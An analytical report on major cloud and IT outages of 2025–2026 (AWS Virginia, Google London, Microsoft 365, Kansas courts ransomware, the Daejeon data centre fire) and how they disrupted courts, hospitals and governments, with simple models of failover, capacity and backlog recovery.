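Evidence about public bodies is limited. Computer Weekly names Lloyds Banking Group and HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, among the organisations affected. It is less clear which of the tax authority's services failed, for how long, and whether they ran in Virginia or depended on it indirectly. AWS's summary does not name customers, so it does not show how many courts or government agencies had trouble.

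The summary does show how the outage could have reached a public body's telephones. Customers of Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre software, had errors handling calls in us-east-1 between 06:56 and 20:20 UTC. Callers heard busy tones or error messages, or could not connect. Some connected calls were silent, outgoing calls failed, and some staff could not log in. Most functions recovered once DynamoDB did, but calls began to fail again at 14:04 UTC, which was 10:04 a.m. in Virginia.

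A benefits office that hosted both its website and its call centre in us-east-1 could have lost both during the working day. Connect failures sound like a busy line to callers, so the office might also have underestimated how many people were trying to reach it.

A critic quoted by Computer Weekly argued that nationally important services are best delivered under national control, and that the government should ask whether AWS could guarantee service in Britain. The tax authority's problems make that a reasonable question, but a service based in Britain can also fail, as one of Google's did exactly a year later.

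### How Google's London zone lost power

According to *Which suppliers could you not work without for a day?* (Heaton, 2026), Google's only cloud region in the United Kingdom is in London and has three availability zones. One of these zones, europe-west2-b, lost all power on the morning of 20 October 2026.

According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), the building had several protections against power loss. Two main feeds, A and B, brought electricity from the grid. Batteries could run the equipment for about five minutes while diesel generators started, and staff could switch by hand to a standby supply. However, a generator test on 14 October had revealed problems, and feed B was disconnected for repairs, which left the building running on feed A alone.

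At 06:53 local time, an underground cable outside the site failed and cut feed A. The generators should have started automatically, but their controller measured the voltage on each feed before the circuit breaker. Feed B was still live at that point, although its open breaker kept power from reaching the building. The controller therefore detected a healthy supply and did not start the generators. A standby controller did not start them either, because it ran the same logic and used the same sensors, which made this a common-mode failure within a single building.

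Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the misleading voltage reading blocked that too. They then tried to switch to the standby supply, but the batteries ran out at 07:00, before they had finished. As with AWS's support centre, the backup failed because a component returned a wrong result and the designers had prepared for it to return no result.

Power returned to the computer halls at 08:20, after the servers had been without it for 80 minutes, but most customers waited about six hours for their services. The sudden loss of power had interrupted storage devices mid-operation, and engineers held back other services while the devices recovered, to avoid losing data. By 13:08, 99.5 per cent of virtual servers were healthy.

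Google's customers had some warning that a zone could fail. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) describes how several redundant cooling systems failed together in another London zone in July 2022. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop led to a cooling failure in a Dutch zone, which interrupted three specialised services for almost 15 hours, according to Google Cloud (2026).

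### Courts, banks and uncertain reports about hospitals

The best-documented effect on a public body was in the courts, where the video platform that HM Courts and Tribunals Service uses for remote hearings in England and Wales failed, delaying some hearings. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reported this in *谷歌雲英國服務大當機 銀行法院癱瘓凸顯基礎設施風險*, drawing on BBC and Guardian coverage. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) also lists court hearings among the activities disrupted.

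During the Google cloud outage, Revolut's customers could not pay by card or withdraw cash for several hours, and some Lloyds and HSBC customers could not log in. Millions of bank customers were without important services, according to *Europe’s financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks* (Seers and Howcroft, 2026).

The evidence about hospitals is weaker. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists hospitals among the affected organisations but names none. *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, a Reuters report published by KSL, mentions complaints about the National Health Service in England on Downdetector, which collects fault reports from users and other sources. The health service had not replied to Reuters.

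Complaints on Downdetector can come from people who have had trouble with something else. Royal Mail also appeared on the site that morning, but told Reuters that letter and parcel deliveries were unaffected. The German branch of the bank ING also had problems with its website and app, but saw no sign of a connection to an outside supplier.

### Why the other two zones did not take over

Many customers had nothing ready in the other zones. Google sells virtual servers, disks and simple databases that exist in only one zone, and customers who want protection must arrange copies and a way to switch to them. In its report, Google treated the loss of these single-zone services as expected but described the wider disruption as unexpected, because customers with work spread across zones also had trouble.

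One reason was a shortage of spare capacity. Suppose a region has n zones of equal size, each using a fraction u of its capacity. If one zone fails, the others can take on all its work only if

u ≤ (n − 1)/n

If one of three zones fails, the other two can absorb its work only if each zone was no more than two-thirds full. If each was 80 per cent full, the remaining two would receive work equal to 120 per cent of their capacity, and a sixth of that work could not run. These figures are illustrative, since Google did not report how full its zones were. It did report that a surge of redirected work filled the available capacity, and that some customers' attempts to switch zones failed as a result. The affected services included Vertex AI Prediction, which runs AI models for customers.

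A customer with a sound plan for starting new servers in another zone may still fail, because other customers have the same plan and all of them depend on the same spare capacity. A test that moves one court's system on a quiet day would not reveal this problem, because the other customers would not be moving at the same time.

The zones also had hidden connections. Google's control planes in the working zones kept sending requests to components in the failed zone and waiting for replies that never came. Some databases had copies of their disks in two zones, but the storage system did not detect the failure because its parts stopped in an unusual order. Most of the databases delayed by this recovered by about 09:00, after power had returned to the failed zone. Automatic failover for AlloyDB, another database service, started up to 95 minutes late because the notice that should have triggered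 it was delayed.

A mistake in placement caused one of the longest failures. Apigee X, a Google service that manages connections between programs, keeps three copies of its data and needs a majority of them to operate. With one copy in each zone, it can keep running if any one zone fails. For some customers, however, two of the three copies were in europe-west2-b. When the power cut took down that zone, only one copy was left, and errors continued for more than seven hours.

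Customers also lacked information. Google's engineers received automatic alerts at 07:04, four minutes after the power failed. According to Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), the first public notice appeared at 09:35 and offered no workaround. At 10:24 Google suggested moving work to another zone or region, but it did not identify the failed zone until 12:12. For most of the outage, customers could not tell from the notices which zone to avoid.

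Bigtable, one of Google's databases, switched automatically to copies in other zones for customers who had paid for and configured them. Dataflow, which processes large batches of data, began sending new batch jobs to working zones within about a minute. Google found no effects outside the London region, whereas the AWS outage had effects beyond its own region. Google Cloud does not name its customers, so it is unclear which of these problems stopped the courts' video platform, or whether the platform had a copy in another zone.

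### What availability zones protect against

Availability zones protect best against local physical faults. They protect less when the fault is in something all the zones share, or when a single cause reaches several sites.

| Outage | What failed | Would servers in another zone have helped? | Would servers in another region have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in Virginia, October 2025 | Software serving the whole region | Little | Yes, if they were already running |
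| Google in London, October 2026 | Power to one zone | Yes, for some customers | Yes |
| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Several data centres | Only if the zone escaped damage | Yes, if the region was out of range |

The Gulf outage had a physical cause that availability zones are poorly suited to withstand. Haranas reports that in March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck several AWS data centres, causing outages in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Further drone activity disrupted its sites weeks later, and customers had to move their work to other data centres. Haranas does not name those customers, and by July AWS's list of major incidents had no entry for the strikes, so the strikes' effect on public bodies is uncertain.

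Distance between zones protects less against an attacker, who can choose several targets on the same day. Let a be the yearly chance of a war in which data centres are targets, and h the chance that a given site is hit in such a war. Each site then has a yearly chance ah of being hit. If strikes within a war are independent of one another, the yearly chance that two given sites are both hit is ah². This is larger by a factor of 1/a than (ah)², the result of treating the two sites' yearly risks as independent.

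With a 1 per cent chance of war, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 100. That factor grows as war becomes less likely, so planners are most likely to misjudge the risk in a region with a long record of peace. The same calculation applies to sites in neighbouring countries. If a ministry in the Emirates had put its spare servers in Bahrain, its two copies would have been in different cloud regions, on different power grids and under different governments, but the same war would have threatened both.

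## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

For almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, an outage of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's hosted email and office software, disrupted courts, legislatures, police forces, ministries and hospitals. *Email stopped for a day* (Heaton, 2026) cites Wired's count of more than 70 affected countries. The disruption was much broader than in the AWS and Google outages, which affected public bodies through particular services, such as the video platform of the courts in England and Wales. The Microsoft 365 outage is the closest precedent so far for one fault that hampers several branches of government at once.

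Exchange Online, the part of Microsoft 365 that handles email and calendars, was the worst affected service. Most users could not reach their mailboxes through Outlook, a web browser or a phone, and some had partial or intermittent access, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report of 20 November. The outage also affected Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and Teams, its chat and meeting service, so many people who lost email also lost Teams, the obvious substitute.

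### How the gateway servers failed

Requests to Microsoft 365 pass through gateway servers before reaching a service such as Exchange Online. If the gateways stop responding, users may be unable to reach a mailbox that is intact. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes how this happened, based on Microsoft's preliminary report.

A July 2026 update to the gateway servers fixed an earlier problem but introduced the defect underlying the outage. Under certain loads, the updated servers suffered from lock contention. A lock lets only one process at a time use a shared resource, such as a table in memory, while the others wait. If requests arrive faster than the processes can take turns, the queue grows until the server stops responding.

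Microsoft had tested the gateways under load, but only on older, weaker machines. These were less susceptible, probably because they run fewer processes at once, so fewer processes compete for the same lock. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar gap in 2024.

Microsoft runs two gateway systems of different designs. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams had a problem and switched automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used. The switch added load and changed the pattern of traffic, and individual servers began to fail in some regions. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service because of an unrelated fault the day before. American offices then reached their busiest hours, and at about 16:20 UTC, late morning on the East Coast, Microsoft's engineers received an alert about a problem with Exchange Online.

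Microsoft stated that the missing capacity had no effect on its own. A simple model makes it easier to see how harmless conditions can combine. Let u be the load on each server when all of them are working, as a fraction of the load at which a server locks up. Let s be the extra traffic from Teams, as a fraction of the usual traffic, and f the fraction of servers out of service. Each remaining server then has a load of

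u(1 + s)/(1 − f)

and stops responding if this exceeds 1. Microsoft's figure for f was about 0.14. The other values in this table are assumptions: u is 0.8 at the busiest time and 0.5 at a quiet time, and Teams adds 10 per cent.

| Conditions | Load on each working server |
|---|---|
| Busy time, nothing wrong | 0.80 |
| Busy time, with Teams traffic | 0.88 |
| Busy time, with 14 per cent of servers missing | 0.93 |
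| Quiet time, with both problems | 0.64 |
| Busy time, with both problems | 1.02 |

Only the last combination exceeds the limit. The real limit probably depended on the kind of traffic as well as the amount, so the model is a simplification.

It also suggests why staged release did not catch the defect. Microsoft had sent out the July update gradually over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Staged release works poorly against a fault that appears only when several unusual conditions coincide. If Teams switched gateways on one day in 100, and a seventh of the servers were missing on one day in 50, the two would coincide about once in 14 years. Waiting longer between stages would hardly have helped, but a load test on current hardware with a seventh of the servers switched off might have caught the defect.

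### How failover made the outage worse

When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management system sent that server's users to servers that still worked. This is ordinary failover and usually goes unnoticed, but this time the redirected users overloaded the next servers, whose users were then redirected too. In the example, the load on each working server rises from 1.02 to 1.76 when half of the servers are out, and to 4.4 when four-fifths are. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

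Failover works when the cause of a failure stays with the broken part. If a server's power supply burns out, its users can move to another server. But if the users' traffic broke the server, moving them also moves the cause. Automatic failover between zones had made the AWS outage of October 2025 worse in a similar way.

The move by Teams created a different problem by making it depend on the same gateway as email. Two gateways of different designs should protect against a defect in one, because the other is unlikely to share it. But a backup that already supports one service puts that service at risk when it takes on more work, and in this case a problem with chat and meetings contributed to the loss of email.

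Microsoft also divides its infrastructure into "capacity units", with gaps between them to keep failures from spreading between regions, but a separate fault let the cascade cross them. If the gaps had worked, the outage would probably have been mainly North American, because demand was at its peak there, and British courts and hospitals might have had email the next morning.

Another way to stop a cascade is to refuse some requests. At a load of 1.02, turning away just over 2 per cent of requests would have kept every server below its limit. Some people would have seen an error message and tried again, while everyone else kept using their email. However, the system must refuse requests before its servers lock up, and Microsoft did not yet know where the limit was.

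Failover is still the right response to most broken servers, though its successes go unreported. The fault in this case was that the gateway had no point at which it would stop redirecting users.

### Why recovery took almost a day

By 19:20 UTC, three hours after the alert, engineers had established that overall traffic had not risen and that the load was high because the remaining servers were handling the work of those out of service. By 22:00, they had restarted many servers, tried to bypass the faulty components and changed settings on some machines, without success. Later attempts to return servers to service brought limited recovery, but many of the servers failed again as soon as they received traffic.

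The model explains why restarting servers a few at a time did not work. In the example, the gateway needs at least 88 per cent of its servers to handle all requests. If only 20 per cent are running, they can handle at most 23 per cent of requests and will be overwhelmed if they receive more. Engineers must either bring back nearly all the servers before readmitting users, or readmit users slowly, much as AWS limited incoming requests in 2025.

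Removing the original trigger is not enough either. If Teams had returned to its own gateway before the outage, the load in the example would have been 0.93 and nothing would have failed. Once four-fifths of the servers had stopped, the same step would only have reduced the load on each remaining server from 4.4 to 4.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams moves to the gateway used by Exchange Online |
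| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 12 November, before 18:20 | More than 80 per cent of gateway servers have stopped responding |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Engineers have traced the high load to missing servers |
| 12 November, 22:00 | Restarts and other measures have not worked |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The effects on users end |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

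Service returned at different times in different places. Microsoft repaired its infrastructure in the Asia-Pacific region first, according to iTnews' *Microsoft 365 recovers with Outlook back online*. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives the official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes, but email began reaching Redmond's own organisation again after nearly 18 hours, at about 10:00 UTC on 13 November. In the hours after 16:10, Microsoft monitored the service and cleared a backlog of messages.

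Customers had trouble finding out what was wrong. Heaton notes that the outage affected the admin centre, the website where an institution's technical staff check the state of Microsoft's services. On the Friday morning, Microsoft was publicly attributing the problem to "elevated load", which described the condition of the surviving servers but not its cause. Microsoft later put its preliminary report in the admin centre, where only account administrators could read it. Kelly (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 outage* that Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible for Copilot, posted a shorter version on X with an apology.

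Microsoft declared an internal "Code Red" emergency after the outage, according to Hale (2026). The next steps in Microsoft's final report run into 2027, and some have no date yet.

### A working day lost in every time zone

An outage of almost 24 hours covers about one full working day in every time zone, although in some places those working hours are split between two dates. The CrowdStrike update, by contrast, reached the United States at night.

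| Place | Outage began (local time) | Outage ended (local time) | Time lost between 9:00 and 17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Thursday 11:20 | Friday 11:10 | 7 hours 50 minutes |
| London | Thursday 16:20 | Friday 16:10 | 7 hours 50 minutes |
| Manila | Friday 00:20 | Saturday 00:10 | 8 hours |

These are the longest losses consistent with the official times. A London office whose email came back at 10:00 on Friday, as Redmond's did, would have lost less than two working hours.

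### Lost communication and lost core functions

Many institutions lost email but could still do their main work. In the House of Commons, members and staff lost access to email and some other services, but the business of the Chamber went ahead on Friday 13 November. The official answer to a member's question, in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026), says continuity arrangements made this possible and normal service returned at 18:00. It also says that not all of Parliament's digital services rely on Microsoft. The UK Supreme Court's online portal remained available.

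In Washington, the outage kept congressional staff from communicating normally on a day when Congress was in session. This would have slowed their work with constituents and other offices, but there is no sign that it stopped members from meeting or voting. Lotz reported that one staff member wrote on X that the legislative branch was "currently paralyzed by the Outlook outage", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

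Emergency crews around Phoenix, Arizona, kept responding to calls while their departments had trouble with email and other communications, according to Caffrey (2026), in *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue*. ABC News found that Baltimore's city services operated normally apart from email delays, and that Unity Health Toronto, a Canadian hospital network, reported no effect on patient care. All these institutions had another way to receive urgent work.

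Email mattered more where work arrived by email, as with requests for protection orders in Maine. Microsoft later cleared a backlog, which suggests that many messages were delayed rather than lost, but a delay could still leave someone without protection that night. Gissou Nia of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made a similar point to Lotz about urgent injunctions. By the time a delayed request arrives, a person may have left the country or emptied a bank account.

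The British police forces whose online forms failed could ask people to telephone instead, but a missing automatic warning is harder to notice because staff who don't receive it have no reason to look for a fault. At a hotel in Brühl, Germany, on 13 November, a faulty dosing system put too much chlorine into a swimming pool. The monitoring system detected this and emailed the staff, who never received the message, according to Heaton's summary of a report in The Register. Paramedics examined more than 15 people, and five went to hospital. The hotel was not a public institution, but hospitals and laboratories also have refrigerators, backup batteries and security software that may send warnings by email.

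Some organisations relied on email to work with one another. UK pharmacies could not get into the National Health Service's email system, which made it harder for them to communicate with doctors' practices and some patients (Marshall, 2026, *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage*). Ireland's health service agreed alternative arrangements for prescriptions with medical organisations (Cunningham, 2026, *HSE, Cork councils and State services hit by global Microsoft outage*). It had also said that its services were unaffected "so far" (The Irish Times, 2026, *HSE services affected as global Microsoft outage hits Ireland*). Both accounts can be true if patients still received their medicines another way, but staff had to arrange this during the outage.

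The courts in England are the clearest case of core work being delayed. In *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*, Breese (2026) reports that cases were cancelled or delayed in magistrates', Crown and civil courts, including the Manchester trial of nine men accused of rape. Lotz quotes the judge in that trial on "the dangers of relying on computers and data systems". It is less clear why losing Microsoft 365 stopped particular hearings. Documents may have been inaccessible, lawyers and witnesses may have been unreachable, or there may have been some other reason. The Supreme Court of the Philippines also announced that the outage had affected it, but this does not establish that it postponed any cases.

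### The minister's assurance and the cancelled operations

On 16 November, the House of Commons debated the outage. Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, told members that emergency departments had remained open and that there had been "no major critical service impacts". According to Breese's account of the debate, Murray also acknowledged that the incident "could have been more serious if it had lasted longer".

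The BMJ, a medical journal, reported serious effects on patients, which Breese also summarises. Almost all NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services in England, had email outages. Some staff turned to paper records, and trusts had to cancel some appointments and operations, including caesareans.

The two accounts are compatible if "critical" means emergency care. Rachel Harrison of the GMB, a trade union, described a serious impact on the health service but thought emergency treatment appeared safe, according to CR Hoy's *Caída de Microsoft causa “grave impacto” en servicio de salud británico (sindicato)* (2026). A union has little reason to play down harm, so her agreement with the minister is some evidence that emergency treatment was safe. But she also warned that staff handling medical and emergency calls could not pass on information, and an open emergency department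 is of limited help if details of a patient's condition arrive late.

Murray's wording leaves out planned care that cannot wait long. A surgeon can postpone a hip replacement for a week, but the pregnancy limits how long a caesarean can be delayed. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, told the Commons about a woman who could not send urgent cancer referrals and a pharmacist who could not dispense prescriptions. Two examples from an opposition politician cannot show how common such problems were, and neither the minister's assurance nor the BMJ's examples include a number of cancelled operations. The evidence suggests that emergency care largely continued, while other care suffered harm of unknown extent.

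The phrase "no major critical service impacts" also covers the whole public sector, including the courts, which had cancelled hearings. A government that counts only emergency services as critical will tend to find that a one-day outage did little damage, because those services are the most likely to have practised working without computers.

### A cascade inside Microsoft, a common-mode failure outside it

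The gateway servers failed in a cascade, each passing its work to the rest as it stopped. This was possible because they shared a defect in the July update. If only a few servers had received the update, the others could probably have taken on their work. A shared weakness can therefore turn a local overload into a general one even when no single event hits all the servers at once.

The outage was a common-mode failure for Microsoft's customers because their email systems all stopped for the same reason and in the same way. It made no difference to a court or a hospital whether Microsoft's servers had failed together or in sequence. Institutions differed in how much they needed email to do their work.

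Microsoft's repairs restored service for all the affected customers, so they did not need technicians to repair thousands of machines, as CrowdStrike's customers had in 2024. But they could not decide what to repair first, as Alameda County's court had done in 2024 when it started with its criminal cases. A court that urgently needed its email in November 2026 had to wait for Microsoft to repair the infrastructure that served it.

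Shared purchasing helps to explain how so many British bodies failed together. In 2023, NHS England agreed a five-year deal with Microsoft for centrally provided licences, according to Lowden and Pye (2026) in *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*. The health services in Scotland and Wales also have contracts with Microsoft, but Northern Ireland's does not rely primarily on the company. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Schools, NHS services and GP practices across Scotland disrupted* that the outage affected at least 17 Scottish public bodies. As many as 99 per cent of British civil servants use Microsoft for communication, according to a figure from the Commons debate.

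For email, such institutions behave almost like a single customer. An institution whose email was down for the whole outage lost it for more than two and a half times the nine hours a year assumed in the earlier example, and nearly all the others lost theirs at the same time.

The outage revived calls in Britain for less dependence on American suppliers. A different supplier would give an institution less protection against losing email than against losing, say, its case files, because an email needs a working system at both ends. Suppose a share m of public bodies use the supplier that fails, and each body writes to the others at random. The share of their messages that can still get through is

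(1 − m)²

If half of the bodies use the supplier, a quarter of the messages get through, and if 90 per cent use it, only 1 per cent get through. A ministry that had moved to another supplier could still send email internally, but if 99 per cent of its outside contacts had stayed, it could reach only the other 1 per cent.

Telephones, web forms and paper do not have this problem if they run independently of the failed service. The Supreme Court's portal was useful because anyone with a web browser could use it, whereas a second email supplier would have helped the court receive messages only from people whose own email still worked.

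## When an outage amounts to institutional paralysis

Judging whether the Microsoft outage "paralyzed" Congress, as one staff member wrote, requires a definition. An outage amounts to institutional paralysis if it meets three conditions:

1. Several institutions stop performing urgent tasks at the same time.
2. The tasks stop for longer than the tolerable outage, which is the longest time a task can stop before serious harm follows.
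3. The bodies that could take over the tasks or intervene have stopped too.

Few outages meet all three, because people usually find another way to do urgent work. Let R be the time until the usual system returns, M the time until staff have a manual procedure working, and S the time until another body takes over. The task resumes by whichever route is quickest, so it exceeds its tolerable outage T only if

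min(R, M, S) > T

Suppose a court loses its email for 24 hours. It opens a telephone line for urgent requests after one hour, and a neighbouring court could take them after three hours. The interruption to urgent requests lasts one hour. If the telephones and the neighbouring court depended on the same failed service, the interruption would last 24 hours.

### Cases near the boundary

On Thanksgiving Day 2026, two weeks after the Microsoft outage began, a cyberattack disrupted the filing and records systems of the Circuit Court of Cook County, which serves Chicago. *'Cybersecurity incident' causes circuit court's paper-only switch* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the court stayed open and hearings went ahead, but people had to file on paper and in person.

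For most lawyers, that meant a delay, but it could be worse for someone seeking protection from a violent partner at night. The Cook County Sheriff's Office's *How to petition for Emergency after-hours Order of Protection* (2024) directs people who cannot complete the paperwork at a courthouse by 4 p.m. to the court's website, and lists a telephone hotline for help. It is unclear whether the attack affected this route. If it did, the court, though open every day, had no obvious way to receive an urgent application in the evening.

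The definition therefore has to apply to tasks, since a building can be open while the work inside has stopped. Neither this attack nor the email failure at Maine's courts amounted to institutional paralysis, because there is no sign that the police and other courts nearby had stopped working too.

Dispatchers who write on cards, as in Phoenix in July 2024, still send out crews. This may prevent dangerous delays on a quiet night but not on a busy evening, when calls can arrive faster than operators can handle them. Suppose a centre receives 60 calls an hour, and each takes three minutes with the dispatch software and six by hand. Working by hand, the centre needs six operators instead of three. Eight operators could cope, but five could handle only 50 calls an hour, and after half an hour a new caller would wait about six minutes.

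A legislature without email is further from paralysis, because members can debate and vote in a room with paper copies of a bill, and few of their decisions have to happen within hours. But a legislature can also intervene when other institutions fail, for example by approving emergency money. A day without email would hardly affect its ability to do so, but being unable to meet during a crisis elsewhere would.

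### How long different tasks can wait

The limits in this table are rough judgements, and the right figure for a task depends on the circumstances.

| Task | Tolerable outage | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answering emergency calls | Minutes | How fast an injury or a fire gets worse |
| Granting emergency protection orders | Hours | When the applicant may next meet the person they fear |
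| First decisions on people in custody | Hours to about two days | Legal limits on detention |
| Paying benefits | Days | How long the recipients' money lasts |
| Receiving most civil filings | Weeks | Deadlines that a court can extend |

In the United States, the custody limit comes from the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in County of Riverside v. McLaughlin. After an arrest without a warrant, a judge must generally decide within 48 hours whether the police had probable cause.

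Civil filings can wait longest because courts control the deadlines, while emergencies such as heart attacks cannot be postponed. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines nationwide for 12 and 13 November 2026 because of the Microsoft outage, according to EconoTimes' *Brazil's Justice Council Suspends Court Deadlines After Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026).

A court shows its priorities when it has to postpone work. In June 2026, power outages closed a courthouse in Cook County. According to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Office of the Clerk of the Circuit Court Advises Public*, new petitions for emergency protective orders went to another courthouse. The court moved preliminary hearings in felony cases to 18 June, other felony matters to 25 June, and traffic and misdemeanour cases to 23 July. The other courthouse could take the emergency petitions because the outages were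 local.

After a fire at a government data centre in September 2025, South Korea set official limits for almost every public computer system, as the technology reporter 한 (2026) explains in *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*.

| Grade | Number of systems | Target for restoring service after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 73 | Within 1 hour |
| A2 | 157 | 3 to 12 hours |
| A3 | 671 | 1 to 5 days |
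| A4 | 14,132 | Within 3 weeks |

These targets are for R, the time until the system returns, but the task itself may be more or less urgent. The police emergency system is in the top grade, with a one-hour target, but a caller cannot wait that long, so officers still need a manual procedure that starts within minutes. Most people could wait longer than an hour for a benefit payment, but the social security information system has the same target, perhaps because many offices need it for other work.

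Before the fire, South Korea had graded its systems largely by number of users. Some systems with few users but a large effect on people's lives had low grades, and staff restored them late, according to an August 2026 report. The committee that regraded the systems also lowered some of the grades that agencies had requested. Agencies have an incentive to describe their own systems as vital, but if every system is graded as urgent, repair crews can't use the grades to decide where to start.

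### Why the harm can outlast the outage

Filings that arrive during an outage still need processing afterwards. Suppose an office receives 400 filings a day and can process 440. If it loses one day, 400 filings pile up. Its spare capacity is 40 a day, so clearing them takes 10 working days. Five lost days leave 2,000 filings, which take 50 working days, or ten weeks. If a filings arrive each day, the office can process c, and it loses L days, the time to clear the backlog is

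La/(c − a)

Small differences in capacity greatly affect how long an office takes to recover from an outage. An office that receives 400 filings a day and can process 420 would need 20 working days to clear the backlog from each day lost. If it could process only 400, it would never clear the backlog.

A backlog can also push an urgent task past its tolerable outage even after the computers are working again. On the morning after five lost days, a request that joins the back of the queue waits about four and a half working days (2,000/440), which is far too long for a protection order. Staff can take urgent requests first, but they have to search 2,000 filings to find them unless the office gave urgent requests a separate route from the start.

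### The Kansas courts on paper

The calculation assumes that staff process nothing during the outage. If they work on paper instead, people get their decisions sooner, but someone later has to enter the paper records into the computer system. This can take a long time, as it did in the Kansas courts.

Before dawn on 12 October 2023, affiliates of a Russian-based ransomware group broke into the Kansas courts' computers. According to Chief Justice Marla Luckert's *2024 State of the Judiciary Address*, technicians disconnected the systems to contain the attack, and this shut down electronic services across the state. The courts refused to pay a ransom, and working backups saved their data. But recovery was not quick, because the experts they hired advised them to strengthen the systems before turning them back on, since an organisation that has been attacked once is more likely to be attacked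 again.

Courts in 104 Kansas counties stayed open and returned to paper. The only exception was Johnson County, which had its own case management system. Lawyers had to deliver documents in person or by fax, post or courier, and pay by cash, cheque or money order, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Judicial branch announces plan*.

The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Supreme Court says state courts will stay open* shows that the website for requesting protection orders was among the services that stopped. It returned in December, about two months later. These requests can wait only hours, so R was far too long and safety depended on M. People could still apply on paper, which helped those who could reach a courthouse or a fax machine.

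Recovery came in stages. When the case management system returned, its records were out of date. The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Judicial branch begins restoring case management system* warned that balances might be wrong because staff were still recording payments made since the attack, so a person who had paid a fine could still appear to owe it. The branch's *Judicial branch reaches another milestone* reported that electronic filing resumed in January 2024, but that new cases still began on paper and a case opened on paper stayed that way until a clerk entered it.

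The courts finished entering the paper documents in May 2024, about seven months after the attack. The imaginary office above, with a tenth more capacity than it needs, would take more than two years to make up for 12 lost weeks. Kansas caught up much faster, partly because typing in a document that a judge has already dealt with is quicker than processing a new one. Some courts also made time for this work by closing their counters for part of the day, and about a dozen clerks formed a team to help other courts, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Kansas district courts finish working through backlog*.

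Kansas had recently moved nearly all of its courts to one case management system. That system stopped in 104 counties at once, but sharing it also made recovery easier, because clerks could help courts in other districts only if they used the same system. Johnson County's separate system had protected it from the outage, but the county was due to join the shared one later in 2024 and would then lose that protection.

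The Kansas outage was long and expensive, but it fell short of institutional paralysis because urgent work continued on paper and the other branches of government could intervene. The executive branch's chief information officer and law enforcement helped with the response. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the courts asked the legislature for at least $2.6 million to pay for the recovery, new security and extra staff. If the fault had also stopped the executive and the legislature, the courts would not have had that help.

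### The Daejeon data centre fire

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the main site of South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. The service runs computer systems for much of the government, and 709 of them stopped. The outage disrupted post office deliveries, the main website for public services, mobile identity cards, and crematorium bookings, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Officials lost their email and used private messaging apps instead.

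On the following Monday, government offices turned to paper (The Korea Times, *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents*, 2025). Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul, opened counters where people could apply in person. The fire had also disrupted the system that locates mobile phones when people call 119, the number for fire and ambulance services. Gyeonggi's fire service began working with the police on sharing their systems, Asia Business Daily reported. This was possible because the police systems still worked. If they had stopped too, the fire service would have had to rely on callers knowing where they were.

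The government's early estimates of the recovery time were too low. On 28 September, it expected to need up to two weeks to restore the 96 systems that the fire had destroyed (Asia Business Daily, *Fifth-Floor Data Center at NIRS Destroyed by Fire, All Core Systems Halted*). A day later, it expected to need up to a month (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). By 8 October, the thirteenth day, staff had restored about a quarter of the 647 systems then on the government's list. The list later grew to 709 systems, and the last came back after 95 days. An office that expects a two-week outage may not hire the staff, rent the space or print the forms it would need for three months.

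Recovery was slow because few systems had a replacement elsewhere. Only 28 of the 647 had a second server ready to take over, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The service also had no backup outside the building for the G-Drive, where officials stored their working documents, because the drive was too large and slow. The fire destroyed the files that about 191,000 officials at 74 agencies had saved on it. Jennings-Trace (2025), in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, put the loss at more than 850 terabytes.

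Repairing a system restores service but not lost data. In the formula, R is therefore infinite for any task that needs a lost file, and staff must recreate the file, find a copy elsewhere or do without it.

The fire also shows that public ownership does not remove concentration. The government ran the data centre itself, and its systems still stopped together because they were in the same building. Public control can protect against other dangers, such as losing access to a foreign company's software. Lotz notes that the International Criminal Court moved away from Microsoft's software after American sanctions raised that fear. But a ministry that replaces a foreign company with a state data centre still needs a second site.

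South Korea now requires a duplicate of each A1 system in a separate, distant data centre, and plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030. It is also reportedly moving 50 systems to private cloud companies in 2026. These changes reduce dependence on one building, but the ministries will share a new dependency if they all choose the same company.

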